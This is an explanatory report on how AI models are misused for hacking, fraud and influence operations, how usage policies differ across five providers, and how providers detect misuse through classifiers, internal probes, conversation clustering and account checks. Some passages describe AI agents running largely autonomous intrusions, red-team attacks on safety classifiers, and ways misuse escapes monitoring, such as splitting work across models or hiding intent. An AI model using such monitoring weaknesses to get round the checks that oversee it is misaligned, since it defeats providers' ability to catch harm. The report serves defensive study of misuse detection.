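Anthropic credits its safeguards for at least part of this. Fable has stricter protections against harmful hacking requests, and the general public has no access to Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. These are plausible reasons, but Fable was also available for only part of the period, so people had less time to misuse it. Any misuse that Anthropic failed to detect would also be missing from its report.

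Weaker models were good enough for serious attacks. One French-speaking activist used Claude in a campaign against European political parties, media and think tanks, and got into the internal systems of at least 14 of 42 targets. The activist also built a search engine to find supporters of a political movement in stolen data. Restricting only the best models would not have prevented these break-ins. By December 2026, an open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 on AISI's hacking tests, so attackers would have a capable alternative even if every closed provider successfully banned them.

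Some threat actors still work hard to get access to commercial models. A Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying unsuccessfully to reach an unreleased Claude model. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* reports that, according to Google, underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. That criminals pay more for stolen access is evidence that free open-weight models don't meet all their needs.

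### Faster old methods or autonomous attacks

Threat actors' choice of model matters more for some tasks than for others. Almost any current model can translate a scam message, but far fewer can break into a company's network with little human help.

In October 2025, OpenAI saw mostly simpler uses of AI. Threat actors were adding it to their existing routines, and the company found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive abilities. Scam centres used ChatGPT for translation, social media posts and staff schedules. Google Threat Intelligence Group gave a partly similar account of the last quarter of 2025, describing productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malware. But in November 2025 it had already warned that some attackers had gone further and were deploying new kinds of malware that use AI while they run.

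The evidence for autonomy became much stronger in 2026. Larsen, a Google threat analyst, wrote in *Adversaries Are Industrializing AI Across the Attack Lifecycle* that his team had for the first time found a criminal using a zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that they believed AI had helped to develop. In September, according to CyberInsider, Google described a criminal who took under six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details, using several AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line.

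Anthropic reports similar speeds. Members of the criminal group ShinyHunters went from one stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another theft by the group, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours. A group of Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates, had agents search around the clock for flaws in security equipment. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

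By November, Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) had declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". It also promotes a Google security product, so the claim deserves some caution. Anthropic, which also sells AI, describes autonomy more carefully. It found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. More autonomy also did not necessarily mean more harm, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

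Both readings are partly right because they answer different questions. The methods in Anthropic's hacking cases were mostly familiar, such as stolen passwords, phishing and attacks on systems that nobody had updated. Some of the flaws were new, but the general ways of exploiting them were already known. However, the attacks now needed less labour, and one person could run attacks on dozens of victims that would previously have required a skilled team. Townsend (2026) reports a similar conclusion from Google in *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns*.

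Even if AI only speeds up old methods, it still leads to more victims, because attackers can make more attempts, though each may be no more likely to succeed. Anthropic adds that when attacks take less effort, attackers can go after targets that weren't worth it before.

Threat actors running scams or propaganda can switch between models with little loss, and their success depends largely on advertising, followers and staff. Long hacking operations depend more on the model's capabilities, so a refusal or a ban can set the attacker back further, as long as the alternative models are weaker.

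## What usage policies forbid and how they are enforced

A provider has to define misuse before it can ban anyone for it. Human reviewers need a rule to apply, and the people who build classifiers need one to label the examples of acceptable and unacceptable requests that a classifier learns from.

Usage policies also affect how developers train their models. According to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), developers often remove training text related to forbidden uses and train their models to refuse requests that would break the policy. The policies in turn depend on the misuse companies have already caught. In September 2025, Anthropic added a section on hacking to its policy, six months after its first report on malicious uses of Claude (Anthropic, 2025).

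### From approving applications to general rules

At first, OpenAI decided case by case what its customers could build with GPT-3. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), the company clarified in February 2021 that it did not permit tools for generating tweets or Instagram posts, and by November 2021 its guidelines listed uses it almost always approved and uses it disallowed. Developers still needed approval for their applications.

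In October 2022 OpenAI stopped making developers wait for approval of their applications, provided they followed its policies. On 9 November, three weeks before ChatGPT's release, it stopped requiring developers to register their applications and began using automated and manual monitoring to find violations.

Requiring customers to get approval in advance gives a provider a description of their plans, though customers can lie. Advance approval is impractical for a public chatbot, where the same person might ask for a cover letter and then a phishing email. General rules let everyone start immediately, but the provider then has to find violations among all the ordinary use.

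In June 2022 OpenAI also tried to establish some common rules by publishing a joint statement, *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), with two smaller developers, Cohere of Canada and AI21 Labs of Israel. The three companies recommended that providers publish rules against material harm, such as spam, fraud and astroturfing (faking public support), and build systems to enforce them. They suggested measures including content filters, limits on the number of requests, monitoring for unusual activity and approval of applications before launch. OpenAI dropped its own approval requirement five months later. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft welcomed the statement.

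The statement left each company to define these harms, and their definitions differed. By April 2024 Klyman had collected the policies of 30 developers, which together listed 127 kinds of forbidden use. Disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but weapons and surveillance each appeared in only seven. Anthropic's policy listed 69 kinds, compared with six in the policy of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Cohere and OpenAI, two of the three companies behind the joint statement, had policies that were among the least similar to the others, partly because their lists were so long. All 30 policies banned illegal content, so a policy with a short list may still be strict.

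### Five current policies

The table compares OpenAI's current policy, in force since 20 November 2026, with Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) and DeepSeek's terms of use (2026). Meta's policy accompanies an open-weight model, while the other four cover services. The information on Google's sanctions comes from a help page, *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*.

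| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Bans breaching or damaging others' systems | Bans hacking and malware, but allows authorised testing | Bans malware, phishing and harm to infrastructure | Bans malware and anything that could disrupt a computer system | Bans intrusion, malware and vulnerability tests without permission |
| Weapons | Bans development, procurement and use | Bans development, design and illegal trade | No separate rule | Bans military uses, guns and illegal weapons | No separate rule |
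| Influence operations | Bans election interference, political campaigning and impersonation | Bans fake accounts, fake news outlets and hidden sponsorship | Bans deceptive claims about democratic processes | Bans disinformation and fake engagement | Bans false information and unlabelled impersonation |
| Fraud | Bans fraud and scams | Bans fraud and scams | Bans fraud and scams | Bans fraud | No separate rule |
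| Surveillance | Bans unauthorised monitoring and profiling | Bans tracking without consent, and building tools for it | Bans tracking without consent | Bans espionage and unlawful collection of private data | No separate rule |
| Who must comply | Users of OpenAI's services | Anyone who sends input to Claude, including through other companies' products | Users of Google products that refer to the policy | Anyone who uses Llama 4 | Users of DeepSeek's apps, websites and API |
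| Sanctions | Loss of access or other penalties | Warning, throttling, limits, suspension or termination | Notice, then restrictions after repeated violations | None listed | Warning, restrictions, suspension, closure or a ban on registering again |

Where a policy has no specific rule against a type of misuse, a general ban often covers the worst cases. Google bans content that facilitates violence or illegal activity, and DeepSeek bans instructions for crimes, so someone who asks for help with a bombing breaks all five policies. The missing rules matter more when the activity is legal. For example, a licensed arms manufacturer that uses a model to design a missile breaks Anthropic's rules but not Google's as written.

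General rules are harder to turn into a classifier. Ropes & Gray's *DeepSeek* (2025) called several of DeepSeek's rules vague. One of them, a ban on using the service to "seek unjust benefits", is still in the 2026 terms. Such wording lets the company act against almost anything it dislikes but gives users little idea of what is forbidden.

Governments also influence what counts as misuse. Klyman found in 2024 that the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Baidu banned content that subverts state power. The bans were in line with Chinese regulatory guidance, which lists 31 risks that developers must address. A classifier trained to enforce such a rule would flag a dissident's essay. DeepSeek's current English terms no longer contain that wording, but they still ban whatever Chinese regulations prohibit.

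Some rules also protect the developer's business. OpenAI forbids customers to use its models' answers to train a competing model, and Anthropic forbids training any AI model on Claude's answers without permission. DeepSeek expressly allows distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Meta has allowed it since Llama 3.1, as long as the new model credits Llama, according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ*. OpenAI justifies its ban on the grounds that safeguards are lost in distillation, but the ban also keeps out competitors.

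### One security test under five policies

Suppose a small clinic hires a security consultant and gives written permission to attack its network. The consultant asks a model to scan the network for weaknesses and then write a program that breaks into one of the servers, to prove the weakness is real.

Anthropic's policy allows the test because the system's owner has authorised it. OpenAI's policy has no such exception, but its wording targets malicious or abusive activity, so it probably allows the test too. DeepSeek bans testing for vulnerabilities without permission. Its terms do not specify whose permission counts, so the clinic's may be enough. Google bans content that facilitates malware but may make exceptions where the public benefit clearly outweighs the harm.

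Meta's Llama 4 policy is the strictest here. It bans creating malicious code, and anything else that could interfere with a computer system, with no exception for authorised tests. The scan might be acceptable, but the break-in program probably is not. A job the consultant could do entirely with Claude could therefore violate the licence if done with Llama, though Meta would have no way of noticing.

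If the clinic had not given permission, the test would be illegal and would break all five policies, even if the consultant's requests were identical.

### From a refusal to a ban

Once a provider suspects a violation, it can respond in several ways:

1. The model refuses, or a filter blocks the answer. Anthropic's policy notes that a block does not in itself mean that the user has broken a rule. The clinic's consultant might run into one while doing permitted work.
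2. The provider warns the user. Google sends notices in its products or by email, and DeepSeek can set a deadline for the user to change their behaviour. According to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, Anthropic added warnings to its list of sanctions in the version that took effect on 12 November 2026.
3. The provider throttles the account, which means that it reduces how much the user can send. This is a nuisance for one person with a few questions, but a serious obstacle for a spam operation.
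4. The provider suspends or closes the account. Google may restrict a user's whole Google account, which can hurt far more than losing a chatbot. Anthropic forbids banned users to return through another account, although the operator of the biology platform did so within days.
5. The provider reports the user to the authorities. OpenAI and Anthropic commit themselves to this in their policies for child sexual abuse. DeepSeek's commitment is wider, covering suspected illegal activity in general, and it keeps the relevant records.
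6. The user appeals. OpenAI and Google both let people challenge a restriction that they consider a mistake.

Providers do not have to follow this order. A warning makes sense for someone who has misunderstood a rule, but warning a fraudster gives them a chance to change tactics. The policies leave such decisions to the company, and outsiders have had little information about how companies make them. In 2023, only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies, and only two gave users any justification when enforcing them, according to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024).

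### Licences on downloaded models

People who download Llama also agree to a usage policy, which licenses such as Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* require them to follow. But Meta acknowledges that it cannot see how they use their copies, so it cannot warn, throttle or ban anyone, and it has no records to give the police.

That leaves Meta with legal action, for which it would have to learn of the violation, identify the person responsible, and then persuade a court that the licence is valid. Klyman points out that these licences rest on copyright, and that it is unclear whether copyright covers a trained model. He also cites an argument that a developer cannot sue someone who got the model from another user.

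When Reuters reported that the Chinese military had used Llama models to develop AI tools, Meta replied that any such use was unauthorised and against its policy. Transformer's *Meta’s AI ‘safeguards’ are an elaborate fiction* dismissed this reply as meaningless because Meta had no means of stopping such use.

That criticism is fair for an army or a criminal gang, but less so for ordinary companies. Klyman expects private companies to comply with these licences to avoid legal trouble. An electricity company, for instance, has a reason to respect Meta's rule against using Llama to run a power grid. He also sees usage policies as a way for developers to shift responsibility to users. Under the Llama licences, users must protect Meta against legal claims over their use of the model.

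Companies that host a developer's models could enforce the developer's rules, but Klyman found little evidence that they did. In 2024, Amazon's cloud service distributed models from seven developers. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60% of the 127 categories, so Amazon would have had to enforce several quite different sets of rules.

Some developers release models without a restrictive licence. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a home computer, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no list of forbidden uses. The model's page, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, links to a usage policy and describes illegal use as outside the model's intended purpose. Klyman notes that such descriptions are not enforceable contracts. The page recorded about 137,000 downloads of this version in a month. The change of licence makes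 almost no difference to monitoring.

### Verified access for defenders

The text of a request often does not show whether a security test is authorised, so Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to check who is asking. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program gives approved security professionals access to its models with fewer blocks. Anthropic says people do not need the program for everyday work such as reviewing code or fixing known flaws, but may need it to confirm that an exploit works or to break into a system with its owner's permission.

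Applicants identify themselves and their organisation, describe their work and confirm that they have certain security measures. For its newest models, Anthropic offers three levels of access. Organisations with an API or enterprise account can apply for any of them, but Anthropic limits independent researchers and other individuals to a level called Defense access.

Approved organisations still face some restrictions. In a letter to one of them in September 2026, Anthropic (2026) said it would still block the development of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. It invited the organisation to report any blocks on permitted work so that Anthropic could review them and improve its filters.

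OpenAI started its equivalent, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals can verify their identity online and companies can request access for a team, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports. In April OpenAI added more levels to the program, and people at the highest level could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on security work. OpenAI says that approved users must still follow its usage policies and that it still prohibits data theft, malware and destructive or unauthorised tests.

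The two companies initially disagreed about how many people to admit. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's plans for wide access with Anthropic's decision to give Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. Wider access helps more defenders, but each approval adds to the risk that the company admits the wrong person or that someone steals an approved account. Anthropic later moved toward wider access. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, it made Claude Mythos 5 available through its product Claude Security and announced plans to expand the verification programme.

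An identity check establishes who holds an account, but not what that person will do with the answers, so these programmes still depend on monitoring. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI may limit its more permissive models where it can see little of how they are used, such as when a customer has an agreement that OpenAI will not store its requests or uses the models through another company's platform.

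These programmes have brought back advance approval for a small number of sensitive uses. OpenAI's November 2026 policy also requires approval for law enforcement, intelligence and national security work, and for intermediaries that give others direct access to its models. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions in contracts with government customers. An agency may therefore be allowed to do something that would get an ordinary user banned.

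### Researchers who test the safeguards

Safety researchers often test a model by trying to get past its safeguards, which can violate usage policies. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing" and circumvention of its safeguards. Anthropic bans deliberate attempts to bypass its safeguards without prior authorisation. GAO's covert test of four leading chatbots depended on this kind of testing.

Critics object that bans on bypassing safeguards discourage the people who might find weaknesses before threat actors do. Klyman cites a finding that none of seven major developers with usage policies gave researchers a comprehensive exemption. Researchers may lose the accounts they need to confirm a flaw, or may decide not to look for one. Better monitoring can make this worse, because a classifier that catches more attempts to bypass safeguards will also catch more researchers.

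OpenAI's policies used to sound less forbidding. In its *Sharing & publication policy*, written when GPT-3 was its main model, the company welcomed research and named potential misuse as an especially important subject. It offered subsidised access and asked researchers to report security problems through a disclosure programme. Today Google's policy allows exceptions on scientific or educational grounds, and Meta considers researchers' requests case by case. But researchers who need permission must get it from the company whose product they are testing, and that company may prefer to refuse its harshest critics.

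One proposed solution is a safe harbour, in which a developer promises in advance not to punish research done in good faith. To be useful, the promise would have to cover account bans as well as lawsuits, because a ban alone can end a study. It would also need conditions that the developer can check, since someone caught misusing a model could claim to be a researcher. For example, the developer could require people to report flaws privately before publishing them and to test only with their own accounts. If an independent body decided who qualified, the developer could not reserve the protection for testers it liked.

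Without a safe harbour, a developer that wants outsiders to attack its model has a reason not to restrict use at all. Klyman gives this as one reason some open-weight research models have no usage policy.

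## How a provider detects misuse on its own service

A usage policy defines misuse, but the provider still has to find it among an enormous amount of ordinary use. Anthropic and OpenAI have described parts of how they do this. Their methods differ in detail but follow roughly the same sequence, which starts while the model is answering and may end much later with a ban.

Take the fraudster who asks a model for a short, friendly email about an overdue invoice. The request can pass through these stages:

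| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the request | The request and the conversation so far | A score that can block the request |
| Signals from inside the model | Numbers the model computes as it writes | A running score for the answer |
| Classifier on the answer | The answer so far, often with the request | A decision to continue or stop |
| Account and payment checks | Log-ins, payment details, volume of use, earlier flags | Accounts that deserve a closer look |
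| Grouping | Summaries of many conversations | Clusters of similar conversations |
| Human investigation | A suspicious cluster or account | A judgement on whether someone broke the rules |
| Action | That judgement | A warning, a limit, a ban or a report |
| Feedback | Confirmed misuse and false alarms | New training examples, rules and filters |

The fraudster's email would probably pass the first three stages, and looks suspicious only when the provider notices that forty new accounts have asked for it. A single conversation may be enough to detect a request for help making a nerve agent, and the provider wants to stop the answer before the model finishes it. A provider therefore needs fast checks on single answers as well as slower checks on patterns.

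### Early moderation classifiers

Three months before ChatGPT appeared, *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) described the classifier behind OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that scores text for developers. The classifier is a small GPT model trained to give eight separate scores, five for sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and three for the most severe forms of sexual content, hate and violence.

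The main difficulty was finding enough examples to learn from. Only about four in every 10,000 sampled prompts (0.04%) involved self-harm, and one or two (0.017%) contained hateful threats.

They therefore used the classifier to find more training data for it. The classifier scored a large random sample of live traffic, and people then labelled some texts chosen at random, some with high scores for harm, and some with scores near 0.5, where the classifier was least certain. The researchers retrained the classifier on the new labels and repeated the process. About 40% of the texts selected this way were harmful, compared with 3.4% of a random sample.

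An early version of the classifier gave the phrase "black women" a high score for hate because such phrases had often appeared in hateful training texts. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 artificial examples, including insults aimed at groups of people and the same insults aimed at objects. Performance on hate rose from 0.417 to 0.551, on a scale that combines the share of harmful texts found with the share of flags that are right, where 1 is perfect. Adding 60,000 labelled texts from live traffic raised it to 0.843, but performance on harassment still reached only 0.453. Only about 5% of the training texts were in languages other than English, and the researchers had not rigorously tested the classifier on those languages.

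The eight categories describe text that is harmful in itself. They don't include fraud, malware or propaganda, so a polite phishing email would probably have passed.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a way to train classifiers when real examples are scarce. Anthropic's researchers wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, for what a model may and may not help with. They used a language model to generate many harmful and harmless examples from the rules, and trained two classifiers on them, one for requests and one for answers. When a new threat appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new examples without waiting for real cases.

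That first system refused 0.38% of live traffic and added 23% to the cost of computing. Its successor, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, also uses signals from inside the model. It covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and works as follows:

1. As Claude writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers for each token (a word or part of a word). A probe, which is a very simple classifier, multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score for harm. It averages the scores over recent tokens, so one odd word does not trigger it.
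2. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a separate classifier based on a small Claude model, which reads the request and the answer together. About 5.5% of traffic gets this far.
3. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. If the result is too high, it stops the answer.

The probe needs almost no extra computing because it uses numbers Claude computes anyway. The whole system adds 3.5% as much computing as the researchers' own version of the older design.

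Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on live traffic for a month without letting it block anything. It would have refused 0.05% of queries. The drop from 0.38% probably overstates the new design's improvement, because the older design refused only 0.073% in their own version of it. These refusal rates are upper limits on the rate of false alarms, since some of the refused queries were presumably harmful.

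To measure what the system missed, testers attacked it roughly 198,000 times over about 1,700 hours. They found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. All the researchers work at Anthropic, but their result is still much better evidence than a score on a fixed list of prompts, because the testers could adapt their attacks.

OpenAI has adopted some similar methods. According to the security company NeuralTrust, GPT-5.6 Sol has classifiers that monitor its internal activity. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses the answer until a separate check allows or blocks it.

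### Classifiers that read the policy

An ordinary classifier learns a policy only from labelled examples, so changing the policy means collecting new labels and retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presented two open-weight models that instead take a written policy and a piece of text as input and produce a verdict with their reasoning. A developer can change what counts as a violation by editing the policy.

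OpenAI had already built a similar tool, Safety Reasoner, for its own use. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. In some launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of all computing. To save money, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out conversations about sensitive subjects such as biology, and has Safety Reasoner examine only those.

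OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compared these tools on three tests:

| Model | All policies judged correctly | 2022 moderation data | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |

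The last two columns are F1 scores, which balance the share of violations a model finds against the share of its flags that are correct. ToxicChat consists of real requests to a chatbot, and the 2022 data comes from Markov and colleagues.

The results in the first column look alarming partly because the test is strict. A model had to judge each text under several policies at once, and a single mistake counted as a failure. With five policies, a model that judged each correctly 86% of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 47% of the time.

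OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform a model that reasons from the policy. Reasoning from the policy is most useful for new threats, when nobody has that many examples. Because the two models are open-weight, a small company that hosts other developers' models can use them too.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million conversations, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones (950) and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest (about 100,000). A second stage then keeps 90% of the correct flags (855) and 1% of the false ones (about 1,000).

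| | Malicious | Harmless | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | – |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | About 100,000 | Under 1% |
| Still flagged after the second stage | 855 | About 1,000 | About 46% |

If a person needed five minutes to check each flag, checking the first stage's flags would take about 8,400 hours. The second stage cuts this to about 155 hours, but it drops 95 malicious conversations that the first stage had caught.

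Even if the first-stage classifier caught all 1,000 malicious conversations, only about 1% of the conversations it flagged would be malicious. Reducing its false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would raise that share to nearly 9%. For rare kinds of misuse, a provider that wants to make its reviewers' work manageable should therefore concentrate on reducing false alarms.

The second stage helps only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found a larger difference between the scores of their probe and a separate classifier than between the scores of two separate classifiers. This may explain why combining the probe with a classifier worked so well.

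The result also depends heavily on how common the misuse is. OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of answers from GPT-5.4 Thinking would not violate its harassment policy, before counting any other safeguards. That leaves about 47,000 violations in 100 million answers. With the same error rates as before, about 31% of the answers flagged by the example's first-stage classifier would be violations.

The number of false alarms a provider can accept depends on how it responds to them. At a refusal rate of 0.05%, a provider blocks 50,000 of every 100 million answers, which is a nuisance for the users affected. Banning that many accounts on the same evidence would be much worse, so a provider needs more than a classifier's score before it bans an account.

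### Account and payment signals

Some of the additional evidence comes from account data. If forty accounts request the same invoice reminder email and pay with the same card, the shared card is better evidence of fraud than the text of the emails.

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises developers who build products on its API to make their users log in, and says that requiring a credit card or an identity card reduces risk further. It also recommends sending a "safety identifier" with each request, a code for each user made by scrambling their username or email address so that OpenAI does not receive the original. If someone misuses the product, OpenAI can trace the activity to that user, so the developer's other customers are less likely to lose access too. The identifiers are optional, so OpenAI cannot always tell a developer's users apart.

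Counting flags by account can also remove many false alarms. Suppose the 100 million conversations in the example come from a million accounts with 100 conversations each. If false flags fall at random, only about 150 innocent accounts will have three or more. The provider could start with accounts that have at least three flags, though it would miss anyone who misused the model only once or twice.

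False flags tend to cluster on certain accounts. A security consultant who asks about software weaknesses every day for legitimate work may repeatedly trigger the same classifier. Repeated flags are therefore good evidence that an account is unusual, but weaker evidence that its owner means harm.

### Grouping conversations with Clio

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding patterns in users' conversations. Language models do most of the reading, because there are far too many conversations for staff to read and people discuss private matters with chatbots.

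Clio first uses a model to summarise what each conversation is about, leaving out private details. Another program converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers, and groups the similar ones. A model then writes a title and a short description for each group, and Clio arranges thousands of groups under broader headings. An analyst can start from the heading "writing", for example, and find an unexpectedly large group about articles written to rank highly in search engines.

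In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. Real conversations are probably harder to sort because they may wander between subjects. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider can afford to do it often.

When Anthropic uses Clio for research, it discards groups with too few users or conversations, and a model removes any group whose description reveals private information. Anthropic switches off both protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. The results can then be traced to individual accounts, and only a small number of authorised staff may see them.

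Clio's main advantage is that it can reveal misuse that no single conversation shows. Tamkin and colleagues report three cases:

- Many accounts asked Claude for search keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke a rule by itself, but together they came from a spam operation.
- Many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexual role-play.
- Several accounts had unusually heavy traffic because their owners were reselling access to Claude.

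Anthropic also used Clio before the 2024 US elections and after it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. In both cases its staff did not know exactly what misuse to expect. Most of the election activity they acted on was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's rules forbade.

Tamkin and colleagues list several kinds of misuse that Clio can miss. Clio finds patterns across many conversations, so a single case of extreme misuse may never form a group. This makes it least useful for some of the most dangerous requests, where a provider depends more on the classifiers that check every answer. Clio's descriptions can also be wrong. Anthropic later warned outside researchers that the descriptions sometimes overstate harm, partly because the instructions for writing them encourage the model to describe safety problems clearly. The model will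 usually report a problem if an analyst asks what is wrong in each conversation without allowing "nothing" as an answer.

### Investigation, action and feedback

For these reasons, Anthropic did not use Clio to ban anyone automatically. When a group looked suspicious, designated staff read the flagged conversations in a secure environment and decided whether the users had broken the rules.

The sexual role-play case shows why a person needs to make this judgement. Anthropic forbids such content but doesn't usually ban people for a single violation. It banned these accounts because they were acting together, which investigators could establish only by comparing the accounts. After an investigation, the provider chooses among the sanctions in its policy, which range from issuing a warning to notifying the police.

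Investigations and group analysis can also expose errors in the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning the conversations in each group were, and compared the ratings with how often Anthropic's classifiers flagged that group. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, but the disagreements revealed that the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, probably because a CV contains so much personal information. The classifiers had also wrongly flagged ordinary programming questions related to security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do.

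In the other direction, the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They flagged only 31% of one group of conversations about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. Both kinds of error can become new training examples. The comparison used Claude's ratings as the standard, so it would not have revealed mistakes that Claude shares with the classifiers.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

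A provider can also study its records of banned accounts. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. They were only some of the accounts banned in that period, and were chosen because Anthropic knew enough about what their owners had done.

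The researchers summarized each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public list of methods that attackers use. The list groups techniques by tactic, such as getting into a network or stealing data. Together, the accounts had used Claude for all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. Two thirds of the accounts had used it to develop malware, and 54 accounts, or 6.5%, had used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

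Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, which is the sum of three parts:

- **Threat, up to 35 points.** This covers how clearly the person meant harm, how skilled they were, and how they tried to avoid detection. Claude graded the skill from the person's prompts and tools.
- **Vulnerability, up to 35 points.** Here the word means how far the model could help with the harm, and how easily the product allowed the person to automate it.
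- **Impact, up to 30 points.** This covers the harm that the activity caused or could have caused.

Security experts more often multiply such factors, because an attack that lacks one of them will fail. Guru and colleagues added them instead, to find which users deserve attention. Suppose someone with clear criminal intent uses Claude to write working malware, and scores 30 for threat, 25 for vulnerability and 0 for impact because no victim is known. Multiplying these scores gives zero, while adding them gives 55. Readers therefore cannot treat the total as the probability of a successful attack, or use it as the expected harm when comparing models.

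The share of the accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second six months. Guru and colleagues think the main reason is that more people were using Claude inside networks they had already broken into. For example, the use of Claude to find valid accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

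They acknowledge that better detection may also have contributed. If Anthropic's investigators became better at recognising serious attacks, the share of high scores would rise even if users' behaviour stayed the same. The selection of accounts could also raise that share, because accounts with detailed records may be those that had done more. The score uses results from Anthropic's safety classifiers, so changes to those classifiers could affect both who was caught and how they scored.

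These figures are also shares of a selected group, the hackers Anthropic caught. They support the claim that those hackers were using Claude for more dangerous work. Guru and colleagues also report that the total number of such hackers was growing, which these figures can't show.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) is probably most useful as a guide to what a provider should look for. The number of techniques someone used was a poor indicator of risk, with a correlation of 0.27. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average, and the most skilled about 20. Accounts that used Claude to move through a victim's network had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The scoring gives such activity a lot of weight, which may explain part of the difference.

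Guru and colleagues single out one attacker with the maximum score of 100, who was behind a spying campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. This attacker used 30 techniques, no more than some low-risk accounts, but unlike them had built software that let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another, with a person making only the most important decisions. MITRE's list had no entry for this. Anthropic has since expanded its classifiers and probes to cover the techniques most closely linked to high scores, and is developing ways to detect long attacks that a model carries out by itself.

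### Innocent-looking pieces and innocent users

Many harmful projects consist of steps that are harmless by themselves, so a classifier that scores one exchange at a time has little evidence of misuse. Reviewing whole accounts and grouping similar ones helps, but only if the steps pass through the same service. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can miss harmful work split across different models, or requests from someone who hides their intent.

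Dual-use requests can serve both attack and defence, so lowering the threshold for hacking requests catches more criminals but also more of the security workers who need to ask the same questions. Anthropic therefore directs high-risk dual-use requests to its verification programme.

Mistakes are hard to avoid in a system like this. In the worked example, about 46% of the flags that remained after two stages were correct. A provider that banned everyone still flagged would remove the people behind 855 malicious conversations and around 1,000 innocent ones. If it waited for stronger evidence, some of the malicious users would have more time to do harm.

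The errors may also fall more heavily on some people. Markov and colleagues found that their classifier was more likely to flag a text as hateful if it contained the word "gay", and they could not fully correct this. People in groups that often face abuse may therefore be falsely flagged more often when they write about themselves.

### The privacy cost of monitoring

Monitoring requires a provider to look at conversations that are almost all innocent, and often to keep them. A classifier that checks an answer as the model writes it can discard the text right after checking it. Grouping conversations and having people investigate them require stored records, and keeping those records longer lets investigators look further back. But stored conversations can leak, and staff can misuse them.

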